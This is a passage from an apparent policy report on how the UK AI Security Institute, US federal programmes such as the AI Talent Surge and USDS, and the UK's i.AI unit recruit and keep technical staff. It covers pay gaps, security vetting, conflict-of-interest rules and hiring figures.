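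AI companies pay far more. A New York Times report, carried by The Indian Express in May 2026, converts AISI's £145,000 ceiling to about $195,000 and describes many staff as having given up multimillion-dollar packages. Even a $2 million package, the least that "multimillion" could mean, would be about ten times the ceiling, a gap that no plausible allowance could close. In October 2023 the Taskforce wrote that it could not compete on pay but could "compete on mission", and that prestige and the chance to learn also drew researchers to the companies.

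### What drew people in

Irving's account is the most detailed. He had worked on AI for ten years, including at OpenAI and DeepMind, and started at AISI in April 2024. He gives two main reasons in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the remaining risks in time to act on them. He also thought one more researcher would make more difference in technical work connected to policy than in safety work inside companies, because the policy work was even shorter of people, particularly senior ones. All but one of the people he consulted agreed that AISI was the better choice.

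Irving also had a personal reason. Safety research inside a company can speed up AI development as well as make it safer. He still thought this tradeoff was worthwhile in many cases, but it made him uneasy, and he was relieved to leave it behind. A company could not easily have matched that relief with higher pay.

The freedom to choose his own work also helped. When he asked what he would do at AISI if others were already handling evaluations, someone asked him what he thought, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He then spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

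He wrote the essay to recruit others. But he had already made a move that required sacrifice, which is better evidence of his motives than what he wrote. Younger recruits made similar choices. Xander Davies, an American who was 25 in May 2026, joined AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, and he leads the red team.

In its job adverts, AISI offers staff the chance to study unreleased models from several rival companies, which no company's own researchers can do. AISI staff can also publish, and they have no product to ship. Some of those interviewed by The New York Times called their time there a "tour of duty", as USDS recruits did. But USDS tours normally had a maximum length, whereas AISI has asked for a minimum. It wanted at least 12 months from a research director and, in Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* listing, at least 24 months and four days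 a week from cyber specialists. A minimum makes sense for research because a half-finished experiment is harder to hand over than a website.

### Vetting, interviews and time to hire

Everyone who joins AISI must first pass a criminal record check and the baseline security check for civil servants. AISI also strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorist check, the lowest level of national security vetting. That check and the next level up, "security clearance", usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. The highest level, developed vetting, usually requires ten years or more.

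Many of the world's frontier AI researchers live in California, so nationality and security clearance rules affect whom AISI can recruit. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality into technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but its policy and operations staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. A researcher who arrives from San Francisco on such a visa would usually have to wait two years before qualifying for the lower clearances. Some work is closed to them for much longer. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, an advert for a job on chemical and biological risks, requires developed vetting, which it describes as "largely restricted to UK nationals". The nationality exemption therefore helps least in the area where a mistake could be most dangerous and where few people understand both AI and biology.

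The selection process is more like a technology company's than a government department's. Applicants for technical jobs submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, and have two to four interviews, the last with senior leaders. AISI tells candidates they don't need to use the "STAR" format (situation, task, action, result), which civil service applicants often have to follow when describing their experience. Its specialists can judge a candidate's code and research directly, which digital service teams also prefer to do.

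AISI does not publish a hiring timetable on its careers page, so the evidence on speed is indirect. The Taskforce went from one researcher to a working group within eleven weeks of Hogarth's arrival, which is very fast for Whitehall. Growth then slowed, from 23 technical researchers in early February 2024 to just over 30 on 20 May, or about one extra person every two weeks. Hogarth wanted 50 to 60 by the end of that year. Irving's appointment was public on 5 February and he started in April, but senior people often have notice periods to serve, so the gap is weak evidence of how long vetting takes.

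In May 2024 Hogarth left readers to "speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy" that the team had overcome.

### Who left

People left at every stage, and some had never meant to stay. Krueger returned to academic work after about six months. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on social harms who had joined in October 2023, left her post as research director within about three months, and Hogarth said she would focus on other projects. Rajkumar, originally the only researcher, resigned in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Adam Beaumont from GCHQ succeeded Oliver Ilott, the first director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

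By November 2026 AISI listed both Irving and Gal as former staff. Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI in October 2023 and became chief technology officer, stepped back from that post and from advising the Prime Minister at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes the change to personal circumstances. She is now vice-chair and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford. Of the three research directors and the chief technology officer in place in May 2024, only Summerfield still had the same job.

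Two and a half or three years is a normal stay for people who came on something like a tour of duty, and AISI has found successors. Pawan Mudigonda, a research director, came from Google DeepMind, and its *About* page names Henry de Zoete, a technology investor and former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, as director. Still, an institute that relies on a few well-known senior people to attract recruits has to keep finding new ones.

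Some staff may have left because of stress. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times report from September 2026, describes several AISI employees on sick leave with stress. It attributes this to a tense schedule for testing unreleased models and worry about how quickly companies were putting more capable ones into use. One former employee thought that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can produce a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture. The evidence is second-hand and includes no resignation rate, but the mission that lets AISI hire people for lower pay plausibly also makes it harder for them to stop working at the end of the day.

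### Counting years of experience

The Taskforce needed a way to show progress before it had any results, so it added up the years its researchers had spent working on frontier AI. Hogarth called the total the unit's "core KPI", or key performance indicator.

| Date | Total frontier AI experience | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 years | 1 |
| 7 September 2023 | Over 50 years | Not given |
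| 30 October 2023 | 150 years | Not given |
| January–February 2024 | 168 years | 23 |
| 20 May 2024 | Not given | Over 30 |
| 2026 | Not given | Over 100 |

The measure had some merit because it directly tracked DSIT's weakness in 2023, when almost nobody there had worked on the most advanced models. A department could not raise the total by giving generalists new titles or hiring consultants who had only read about AI. The total was also easy to calculate and easy for a minister to understand.

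A few senior hires can sharply raise a team's combined years of experience. Suppose a team has ten researchers with five years' experience each, or 50 years in total. If it hires five people with ten years each, the total doubles while the headcount grows by only half. If it instead hires ten recent graduates with one year each, the headcount doubles but the total rises by only a fifth. The larger team could probably run more tests, though the more experienced one might design better ones.

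Irving's experience illustrates the effect on the real figures. In February 2024 Hogarth credited him with eight years in machine learning, nearly three times the whole department's total in June 2023 and almost half the 18-year rise between November and January. He did not start until April, so Hogarth may not have counted him in the January total. If that total covers the same 23 researchers, they averaged a little over seven years each.

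The early growth looks more impressive than it was because the total started so low. The Taskforce described the sixteenfold rise from 3 years of experience to over 50 as an increase of "an order-of-magnitude" in the state's capacity, but hiring any three or four experienced people would have produced most of a tenfold rise. In October the unit equated experience with output even more directly, reporting that it had tripled the capacity of its research team because the total had gone from 50 years to 150. The figure does not show whether the team could do three times as much work. It is also unclear whether a professor who came in for part of the week counted in full.

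The total also leaves out relevant skill. Someone who has spent twenty years breaking into computer networks or handling dangerous pathogens may have no frontier AI experience, and so would add nothing to it. AISI needs such people to judge whether a model helps an attacker, and it was advertising for them by early 2024. By May, Hogarth had dropped the measure from his progress report and was listing headcount and finished products, including published test results and Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Counting experience was a reasonable stopgap for a unit in its first six months, but it would have been a poor guide to an institute that had begun testing.

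### The chair's investments

Recruiting people with frontier AI experience almost inevitably creates conflicts of interest, because most of them gained it at the companies whose models AISI tests. Leung came from OpenAI, Irving had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, and the earliest recruits included people from DeepMind and Microsoft. Others came from non-profits and university centres with looser ties to these companies, such as Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

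Hogarth's case was the most visible, since he had invested in AI companies before he took charge of examining them. In September 2023 Baroness Stowell, who chaired the House of Lords communications and digital committee, asked DSIT what it had done about this. Munby (2023), the department's permanent secretary, answered in October that she had reviewed his direct and indirect holdings and that they had signed a joint statement of the measures. She declined to publish the statement, saying it was commercially sensitive. She wrote that the department was still putting the measures in place, four months after his appointment.

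DSIT later released the main terms. According to its *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, his investments in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI fell directly within the unit's scope. He sold the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that DSIT had judged out of scope but that became a Taskforce partner. DSIT set the sale prices at the June 2023 value so that he could not profit from anything that happened after he became chair.

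Hogarth, who has a mortgage, called the decision "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times was reporting that it could soon be worth $900 billion.

The other terms are less strict. Hogarth agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to pass on confidential information. He remained a general partner at Plural, an investment firm, but agreed to take no part in its decisions to buy or sell companies directly within AISI's scope. Enforcing these terms depends largely on his own care and that of his colleagues. But the chair's post took only 10 days a year under the term that began in February 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, and few investors would give up their whole business for that.

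Everyone else at the Taskforce came under DSIT's ordinary conflict policy.

### Jobs after AISI

The business appointment rules govern what civil servants may do after they leave government. They aim to prevent officials from favouring a possible future employer, to stop them from exploiting contacts or sensitive information after they leave, and to stop firms from gaining an unfair advantage by hiring former officials. How strictly the rules apply depends on rank, according to the government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, updated in October 2025.

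| Rank on leaving | How long the rules last | Jobs that need approval | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretary or director general | Two years | All | Prime Minister, advised by the Civil Service Commission |
| Director or deputy director | Two years | Those that meet a trigger | The department |
| Below the Senior Civil Service | One year, exceptionally two | Those that meet a trigger | The department |

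There are seven triggers, including having had official dealings with the new employer in the last two years of service and having seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors. Almost anyone who tests models at AISI and then joins an AI company would meet at least one. A researcher who had spent a year attacking Anthropic's safeguards and then accepted a job at OpenAI would probably meet both.

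Such a researcher must ask DSIT before accepting the new job. The department can approve the move without conditions, or it can impose a waiting period, a ban on lobbying the government or a period away from certain work at the new employer. The conditions can last up to two years after the last day of paid service.

Most of AISI's technical staff probably rank below the Senior Civil Service, because their base salaries stop at £74,605, so they fall under the lightest version of the rules. That version was designed for officials whose knowledge is worth less to companies, whereas a junior member of AISI's red team may know how to defeat the safeguards of three rival companies. DSIT could extend the period to two years for exceptional roles, and AISI's testers are obvious candidates. The department publishes summary details of its decisions only for directors and deputy directors, so outsiders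 have no routine way to learn what it has required of other staff.

Eric Pickles, who had chaired the committee that advised on the most senior cases under these rules, told MPs in June 2025 that the committee was "dead in the water, next to useless" (Markson (2025), *Revolving-doors shakeup*). The government abolished it that October and gave its job to the Civil Service Commission. This changed little for most leavers, because departments still handle the vast majority of applications, as Stuart acknowledged in *Advising on exits* when she took on the new duty as head of the commission. In April 2026 the commission began its first audit of how departments treat applications below director general, the part of the system that matters most for AISI (Markson (2026), *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules*).

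### Matt Clifford and Anthropic

The argument became public in September 2026, when Matt Clifford joined Anthropic. He had been vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, written the government's AI action plan and advised the Prime Minister on AI until the previous year. According to The Stack, his new job was to lead Anthropic's work with governments outside North America. He intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI.

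Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the new job a "global lobbying role" and the combination "a clear conflict of interest". The Business and Trade Committee asked what assessment the department had made before approving the arrangement. On 7 September Clifford announced that he would resign from ARIA so that the Anthropic job would not become a distraction, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). At the Secretary of State's request, he agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that for those two months the head of an agency that licensed Anthropic's technology would also be the Anthropic executive who dealt with governments.

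Clifford did not test models, and the complaint was about ARIA, so the case is poor evidence that AISI's results are biased. It is better evidence of weak safeguards, because the department had apparently approved the arrangement and Clifford gave it up only after an MP objected in public. A red-team researcher who changes employer is unlikely to face the same scrutiny from Parliament.

### Whether AISI is too close to the companies

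Some critics worry more about the institute than about individuals. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) observes that AISI could look like "a taxpayer-funded helper" to several multibillion-dollar companies, since it finds their faults for them but cannot make them act. Officials concluded early on that they should avoid antagonising the companies. AISI has since signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft, and its red team job advert mentions possible collaboration with staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

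Irving accepted part of this when he spoke to TIME. He wanted to preserve good relations with the companies and thought such a relationship was hard to avoid in a "purely voluntary regime". If he is right, stricter rules about shareholdings and later jobs would not solve the problem. Without a legal right of access, even researchers who had never worked in industry would have to ask OpenAI for its next model, and would have the same reason to be polite.

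The usual defence of hiring from the companies is that nobody else has the skills, which was close to true in 2023. Until AISI began work, according to TIME, tests of this kind had been possible only inside the companies, and DSIT's single researcher could not have run them. Refusing to employ industry researchers would have left the companies assessing themselves. The White House seems less relaxed about such backgrounds, judging by its removal of Collin Burns from the US centre.

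The defence is weaker now that AISI has more than 100 technical staff and can train its own people, and it always justified hiring people better than it justified letting them leave without restrictions. AISI may need someone from DeepMind, but it doesn't need to let that person return the following week with what they know about OpenAI. A long unpaid wait would deter recruits who have already given up most of their earnings, and AISI would probably lose some of its best candidates. But departments can pay leavers while they wait, with the Cabinet Office's involvement. Six months' pay at AISI's top rate would cost about £72,500 per person, before pension and other costs. With a budget of £66 million a year, AISI could afford that for the handful of departures that would justify it.

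## Hiring AI staff through the US Digital Service and its sister programmes

While AISI was recruiting researchers for a single unit, more or less one at a time, the American government was trying to hire AI staff for every federal agency at once. It gave part of the job to its existing digital service teams. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set agencies more than 100 tasks on AI and launched a hiring drive that the White House called the AI Talent Surge.

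### The order and the task force

The order gave the White House's budget office, OMB, and its science policy office, OSTP, 45 days to decide which work most needed AI staff. By the same deadline, the President's deputy chief of staff for policy had to convene the AI and Tech Talent Task Force, which would speed up hiring and track the results. Its members included the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, GSA's technology division, and the councils of agencies' personnel, data and AI chiefs. The task force sent its report to the President on 26 April 2024.

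USDS and two fellowship schemes at GSA also had 45 days to draw up recruitment plans. The Presidential Innovation Fellows, on which Britain had modelled its No10 fellowship, placed senior people in an agency as advisers for a year. The US Digital Corps, a Biden administration scheme, hired people early in their careers for two years and then moved them into permanent federal jobs.

USDS also worked with OSTP on a single web page where AI specialists could find federal jobs. By February 2024 the page had sent about 2,300 applications to USDS, the two fellowships and a Census Bureau team, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) found that agencies had fully met all 13 of the order's requirements that it checked. But several of these only required an agency to write a plan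 or consider an option, so meeting them all is little indication of how many people were hired.

### Ordinary federal hiring and the expert assessment

Ordinarily, a federal agency posts a job on the USAJOBS website, and applicants send a long résumé and often rate their own expertise in a questionnaire. A human resources specialist, who may know nothing about software, decides which applicants are qualified and ranks them. Military veterans get preference. The manager then receives a list, called a certificate, and under the traditional "rule of three" could choose only from the top three names.

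The usual federal hiring process favours people who know how it works. *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, a 2026 essay by a former OMB official published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, describes a nationally known programmer whom the Defense Department at first rejected because the résumé didn't use the official keywords. The U.S. Digital Service's *Changing how the government hires technical talent* explains that managers who receive a list of people they think unqualified often cancel the recruitment and start again. Before the reforms, only half of the technical jobs on USAJOBS led to a hire, according to Federal News Network's *Agencies find higher quality candidates under new Digital Service, OPM hiring pilot*.

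In January 2019, almost five years before Biden signed the order, USDS and OPM began testing a response to this problem, the Subject Matter Expert Qualification Assessment (SME-QA). People who do the job work with HR specialists to define its requirements, then read the résumés themselves and test the stronger candidates with interviews or written exercises. Only those who pass count as qualified. Veterans' preference applies after that, because otherwise a veteran who had overrated their own skills could rise to the top of the list, where a manager could not easily pass them over.

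USDS improved the method with each round of hiring, much as it would have developed a website. The first pilot, at the Department of Health and Human Services, took three and a half months to get from job notice to a list of qualified candidates. The National Park Service cut that to two months by running two rounds of interviews at the same time and dropping the "borderline" mark. For the next round, USDS built software for reviewing résumés and booking interviews, and producing the list took five and a half weeks. The Park Service hired 13 of the 25 people who passed, whereas the earlier recruitments that USDS used for comparison had produced no hires from their lists.

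The U.S. Digital Service counted 6,450 applicants across 17 recruitments. Experts passed 933, agencies selected 406, and 274 accepted. The main drawback of having experts assess applicants is that agencies have to take time from the experts' ordinary work.

### Direct hire, temporary appointments and shared pools

Direct hire authority lets an agency hire any qualified applicant without ranking candidates, applying veterans' preference or following the rule of three, according to OPM's *Direct Hire Authority*. The agency must still advertise the job and check that applicants are qualified. On 29 December 2023 OPM granted this authority for AI work in four occupations, including computer scientists and IT specialists, until the end of 2028. By April 2024 about 30 per cent of AI job notices had used it, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force. Direct hire saves time but doesn't help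 an HR office recognise a good engineer, so it works best alongside an expert assessment.

According to Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* (2024), OPM allowed temporary appointments under "Schedule A" in the same memo. Schedule A is part of the excepted service, so it is exempt from the competitive hiring rules above, which cover most civilian federal jobs. Agencies could use it to fill posts that carried out the order, and could change the usual qualifications for them. The task force put the maximum term at four years, which is also the longest normal tour at USDS.

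A shared applicant pool lets several agencies hire from a list produced by one job notice and one assessment. Ordinarily each agency writes its own notice and runs its own assessment, often for one job. In January 2024 OPM used a shared pool to recruit senior data scientists, after ten experts from nine agencies met to decide what the job required. It planned to take applications for five days or until it had 750, Federal News Network reported.

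USDS lists an earlier recruitment of data scientists for several agencies that had 513 applicants for 62 vacancies. Experts passed 107 applicants, agencies selected 105 and 50 accepted. Twelve posts stayed empty because more than half of the people selected did not take a job.

Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, told a Senate committee that agencies could not combine direct hire with pooled hiring, so they would still have to run a separate process for each job. OPM seems to have found a way to combine them. Its *Cross-Government Hiring* (February 2025), a form for agencies that want data scientists, offers candidates from a multi-agency recruitment that used both direct hire and expert review of résumés. If the form refers to the January 2024 pool, as the grade and occupation suggest, agencies were still choosing from that list a year later, by which time many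 of the best candidates had presumably found other work.

The former OMB official's essay gives several reasons why pools stall. Agencies didn't trust screening they hadn't done themselves, so they repeated it. Their needs changed during recruitment. Many managers never heard that a list existed, and others needed permission to open it. Some pools still worked well when the White House pushed agencies to use them. OPM returned to the method in December 2025 for the US Tech Force, a scheme for early-career technologists.

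None of these tools raised pay very much, and none was equivalent to AISI's allowance, which can almost double a researcher's base salary. OPM reminded agencies in February 2024 of the incentives they could already offer, such as recruitment bonuses and help with student loans, and sent Congress a proposal for higher limits.

### Training the recruiters

Faster hiring rules help little if hiring staff don't know how to find engineers. Before a job fair in October 2023, USDS, OPM and other partners gave HR staff, hiring managers and technical leaders a five-part course on recruiting from the private sector, according to the government's progress page *Strengthening and Empowering the Federal Workforce*. USDS, OPM and OMB then planned a four-month pilot course, to start in summer 2024, that would teach hiring staff to explain an agency's technical work to outsiders and to approach candidates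 directly instead of waiting for applications.

In November, OPM (2024) still described the course as a pilot and gave no results, so it is unknown whether the course shortened recruitment or improved hiring. The task force also wanted a permanent technical recruiting team to work across agencies, and the President's fiscal 2025 budget requested $5 million for it.

### The numbers in the April 2024 report

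The task force's report breaks down the first five months of hiring by route. It also counts "AI-enabling" staff, whose work helps an AI project succeed and who can include lawyers, programme managers and recruiters.

| Route | Rise in AI applicants | Hires, 30 October 2023 to 31 March 2024 | Planned, April to August 2024 | Planned, September 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDS | 2,325% | 1 | 7 | Undecided |
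| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 604% | 21 | 13 | Undecided |
| US Digital Corps | 176% | 0 | 52 | Undecided |
| Agencies hiring directly | About 200% | Over 150 | None given | Over 500 |
| Total | About 288% | Over 172 | Over 72 | Over 500 |

USDS attracted 3,109 new applicants, 507 of them with AI or AI-enabling skills. By 31 March it had hired one AI specialist, or 0.2 per cent of the 507. The seven further hires it planned would raise the rate to 1.6 per cent. If the increase of 2,325 per cent refers to the same 507 people, it started from a low base of about 21 such applicants in a comparable period.

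The report's text and table give different figures. According to the text, USDS had hired 23 technologists and would hire "8 more" AI or AI-enabling experts by 1 May, whereas the table lists seven planned hires by the end of August. The 23 were probably technologists of all kinds, and the eight were probably the one AI hire already made plus the seven to come, in which case "more" is a mistake. If all 23 did have AI skills and the eight were additional, USDS would have hired 6 per cent of the 507, but the table would be badly wrong.

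Sources also differ on what the figure of 94 hires for the three programmes covers. GAO treated it as additional to the hires already made. Nextgov/FCW's *Here's how the government's AI and tech hiring surge is going* gives it as the total from autumn 2023 to the end of summer 2024, and the table supports this, since the 22 hires made and 72 planned add up to 94.

The two GSA programmes expected to hire 114 technologists in 2024, including 35 AI specialists and 51 people in AI-enabling roles. These 86 match the table's total of 34 Fellows and 52 Digital Corps members, so every Fellow of that year counted towards the surge, including the 21 hired before the fellowship's first AI cohort started.

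### Applicants or hiring capacity

One possible reason USDS hired so few of its AI applicants is that five months is a short time in federal hiring, which still took 87 days on average in August 2026, according to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. But USDS hired 23 technologists in those five months, so its own process was working.

The applicants may also have been weaker than they looked. The count of 507 is probably based on the skills people said they had, and USDS wanted senior staff. In the SME-QA recruitments, experts passed about one applicant in seven, and a third of the people selected turned down an offer. At those rates, 73 of the 507 would have qualified, and about 50 of them would have been willing to take one of the eight jobs. This is a rough estimate, since the earlier jobs were mostly less senior, but it would have to be about six times too high before a shortage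 of qualified applicants limited hiring.

USDS probably had a greater shortage of posts and money than of candidates. The President's budget requested $20 million for AI and technology talent there. Other agencies probably had the same problem. They planned to hire over 500 more AI staff by September 2025 but reported needing over 350 beyond that, even though applications for such jobs had doubled compared with the previous two years. In a small government survey, more than half of the 161 federal employees thought their organisations lacked the right positions to build, manage or buy AI.

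Demand at the job fairs also exceeded what agencies could handle. The October 2024 fair had some 200 agency representatives for over 2,000 registered attendees, with about 3,400 more people on the waiting list. In Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts*, Jennifer Anastasoff, who helped found USDS and later co-founded an organisation that recruits technologists for government, said that many skilled people wanted to join but could not find their way through the process.

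Hiring capacity therefore limited recruitment for most of these jobs more than the supply of applicants did. The evidence does not cover the few people who can test a frontier model, who were scarce everywhere. The number of general applicants does not show how many of these specialists would have accepted a federal salary.

### The totals for 2024

The White House reported over 150 hires in April, over 200 in July and, in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), over 250 at the end of October. OPM gave the same figure of over 250 in November, and it appears to be the final total for the year.

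Hiring appears to have slowed. Agencies and the programmes together made at least 172 hires in the first five months, or about 34 a month. If the October total counts people in the same way, they added about 78 in the next seven months, or 11 a month. The three programmes had expected to hire 72 more people by the end of August, and Homeland Security's new AI Corps hired over 30. Together these would have brought the total to about 274, rather than about 250, even if no other agency had hired anyone. Either some programmes missed their targets or the later count was stricter. The October fact sheet refers to "AI practitioners", which may leave out some of the AI-enabling staff counted in April.

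Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) counted 318 adverts for federal technical jobs in 2024 that specified AI skills, about 9 per cent of all technical listings, so a total in the low hundreds of hires is plausible. Many of these recruits were still on probation, and so easy to dismiss, when the mass job cuts of early 2025 began.

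The totals also exclude the Defense Department, which planned to hire over 2,500 AI and AI-enabling staff by the end of fiscal 2024 and over 9,000 by the end of 2025. The department probably defined AI jobs much more loosely, given how large those numbers are.

### The DHS AI Corps

The Department of Homeland Security set out to copy USDS inside a single department. In February 2024 it announced a "hiring sprint" for 50 AI experts, who would be based in its chief information officer's office and work across its agencies. Alder, in *DHS seeks 50 artificial intelligence experts for new AI Corps*, reported that the department would use OPM's new authorities. The task force later called the AI Corps one of the most successful uses of direct hire.

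Michael Boyce, whom the department chose that spring to direct the AI Corps it had modelled on USDS, had himself worked at USDS and at OMB, where he helped write parts of the October 2023 order, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS names Michael Boyce to lead its AI Corps*.

The department announced its first ten recruits on 25 June, about 20 weeks after the sprint began. They came from employers such as Google, McKinsey, the Defense Department and the US Naval Observatory, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS hires initial cohort of 10 to join its AI Corps* (2024). By the end of October the corps had over 30 members. This hiring was quick for a federal department, though slower than the Taskforce's in its first eleven weeks in London.

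The corps planned to help officials use AI against fentanyl trafficking, online child abuse and cyberattacks, and in immigration services. Recruits with a background in consulting or data analysis could be useful there without having trained a large model, so the corps could draw on a much wider group than AISI could.

### Hiring at the US AI Safety Institute

The US centre, then still the US AI Safety Institute, recruited its leaders differently. In April 2024 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, named five of them. According to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Paul Christiano became head of AI safety, Adam Russell chief vision officer, Mara Campbell acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, and Rob Reich senior adviser. The fifth, Mark Latonero, came from OSTP to become head of international engagement (Axios, *Biden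 administration taps top AI talent*, 2024). Russell had run an AI division at the University of Southern California (Government Executive, *NIST adds 5 new members to its AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

Christiano brought the institute testing expertise from outside government. He had run the team at OpenAI that worked on making language models follow human intentions, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. There he started one of the first programmes in which outsiders tested companies' frontier models, which later became a separate organisation called METR. NIST (2024) expected him to guide the institute's own evaluations. AISI hired from the same circles, and Christiano had already advised the Taskforce in London.

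His appointment may have caused trouble inside NIST. Before it was made, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* cited at least two anonymous sources who said that staff had threatened to resign over it. Effective altruism is a movement concerned with doing the most good, and some of its members put great weight on the risks of AI. The article does not show that anyone left.

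The digital service programmes do not seem to have recruited any of the institute's testers. The task force, White House, OPM and GAO accounts of the talent surge name no tester who came through USDS, the Fellows or the Digital Corps. The October 2024 White House list puts the institute's first pre-deployment tests under safety and security, and the talent surge in a separate section with different examples. In June 2024 Mulligan, the principal deputy US chief technology officer, wrote that the new recruits had already helped develop policy on the government's own use of AI, but "will be working" on the safety of powerful models.

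This conclusion rests on a lack of evidence and could be wrong. The Fellows worked in many agencies, and one of them may have spent a year at NIST. The institute may also have used the direct hire or Schedule A authorities, which were open to any agency with suitable jobs. The contrast with Britain is still striking, because the No10 Innovation Fellowship publicises its fellows' part in pre-deployment testing, and the American programmes had good reason to publicise similar work.

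### Adoption and oversight

No agency published a breakdown of the surge by type of work. The task force gave the surge three aims: using AI in government, building the capacity to make policy and regulate, and strengthening research. The second could include oversight of companies, and officials listed AI safety among the areas that most needed staff. But the examples of recruits' work in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) all concern adoption: using AI to help with permits, advising on federal investment in AI, and writing policy for the government's use of it.

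If they met their plans, the Fellows, the Digital Corps and USDS hired 94 people, and the AI Corps hired at least 30 more. That is about half of the 250 hires, and nearly all of these people probably went to help agencies with their own technology. Agencies hired the other half directly, and it is not known how many of them worked on oversight.

The institute's budget of $10 million a year could have paid for at most about 40 staff, at roughly $250,000 each including benefits. That is 16 per cent of the surge, and the institute certainly had other costs. Some regulators may also have hired AI specialists. Even so, well over half of the surge's hires probably worked on AI adoption, and no more than a tenth on testing companies' models.

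## Building AI tools for departments: the Incubator for AI

The AI Talent Surge spread its recruits across many federal agencies. Britain instead put many of the people meant to help government use AI into a single unit, i.AI.

### From the Cabinet Office to GDS

In its first months in the Cabinet Office, i.AI estimated that it would need £101 million before inflation over the five years to 2028–29, or about £20 million a year, according to the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). When the report came out in March 2024, the government replied that it was more than doubling the team, according to Computer Weekly's *Government needs realistic plan for adopting AI says NAO*.

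By mid-2026 i.AI had about 60 staff, fewer than the 70 the government planned in 2023. Most came from outside the civil service, and engineers worked alongside designers, product managers and career officials. The unit's *About us* page lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the places where former staff now work, along with the NHS and the Ministry of Justice. AISI also loses staff to AI companies, but an i.AI engineer who has built a planning tool leaves with much less sensitive knowledge than an AISI engineer who has attacked several companies' safeguards.

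In early 2024 it was unclear who was in charge of the government's own use of AI. The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) set digital strategy, i.AI was supposed to provide shared AI infrastructure, and DSIT wrote guidance and led on public sector innovation. The National Audit Office warned that these roles could overlap and found that the draft strategy made no department accountable for the whole. In July 2024 CDDO and i.AI moved to DSIT, which brought the three roles into one department, and in January 2025 both were merged into GDS. These changes resolved most of the National Audit Office's complaint about accountability, but they also tied i.AI's choice of projects to the priorities of GDS and its ministers, which changed sharply in 2026.

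### From an idea to a trial

Some of i.AI's ideas come from officials, and others come from hackathons, short events at which programmers build rough solutions to government problems. More than 200 technologists took part in i.AI's summer 2024 hackathon. A tool can also start with a partner that already has a problem to solve. For example, i.AI built a tool called Extract with the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), which wanted councils' old planning records in digital form.

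A tool then goes through stages much like those GDS uses for any online service, and the tests get stricter at each one. While building a prototype, i.AI sets out how it expects the tool to produce its benefit and checks whether its output is accurate. At the "alpha" stage, the team interviews or surveys early users and starts recording time saved. At "beta", *i.AI's approach to evaluation* calls for stronger evidence, including randomised controlled trials, which assign access to the tool by chance. A tool that does well may become a shared government service or pass to a single department. i.AI also publishes code so that others can carry on with a tool.

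By August 2025 i.AI had built 22 prototypes in a year, 11 of which had reached alpha or beta, according to GDS's *The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2025). That is a high proportion for experiments, but it is a poor guide to how many tools officials went on using, because a tool can reach alpha with only a few users. In a blog post that month, listed on the unit's *Insights* page, James Lowe of i.AI warned that a team can have a much-admired demonstration and no users.

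The Prime Minister sponsored the AI Exemplars, a group of projects across government that included Extract. GDS picked the projects it thought most promising from a longer list and promised to stop weak ones quickly, though its account does not include a scoring rule.

In spring 2026 Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told a House of Commons committee that DSIT had closed four tools: Redbox, Caddy, Medguard, which supported pharmacists, and Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) quotes Murray as saying that the pilots had shown how AI could make offices more efficient, but that widely available products had since overtaken several of them. DSIT wanted to move its experts to "frontline big bets" in areas such as social housing and education. Parlex was closed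 even though it had more than 700 active users and had reached the Cabinet Office and the Prime Minister's office only the previous November. Even a popular tool could be closed if the public did not use it directly and the government could buy something similar.

### Redbox

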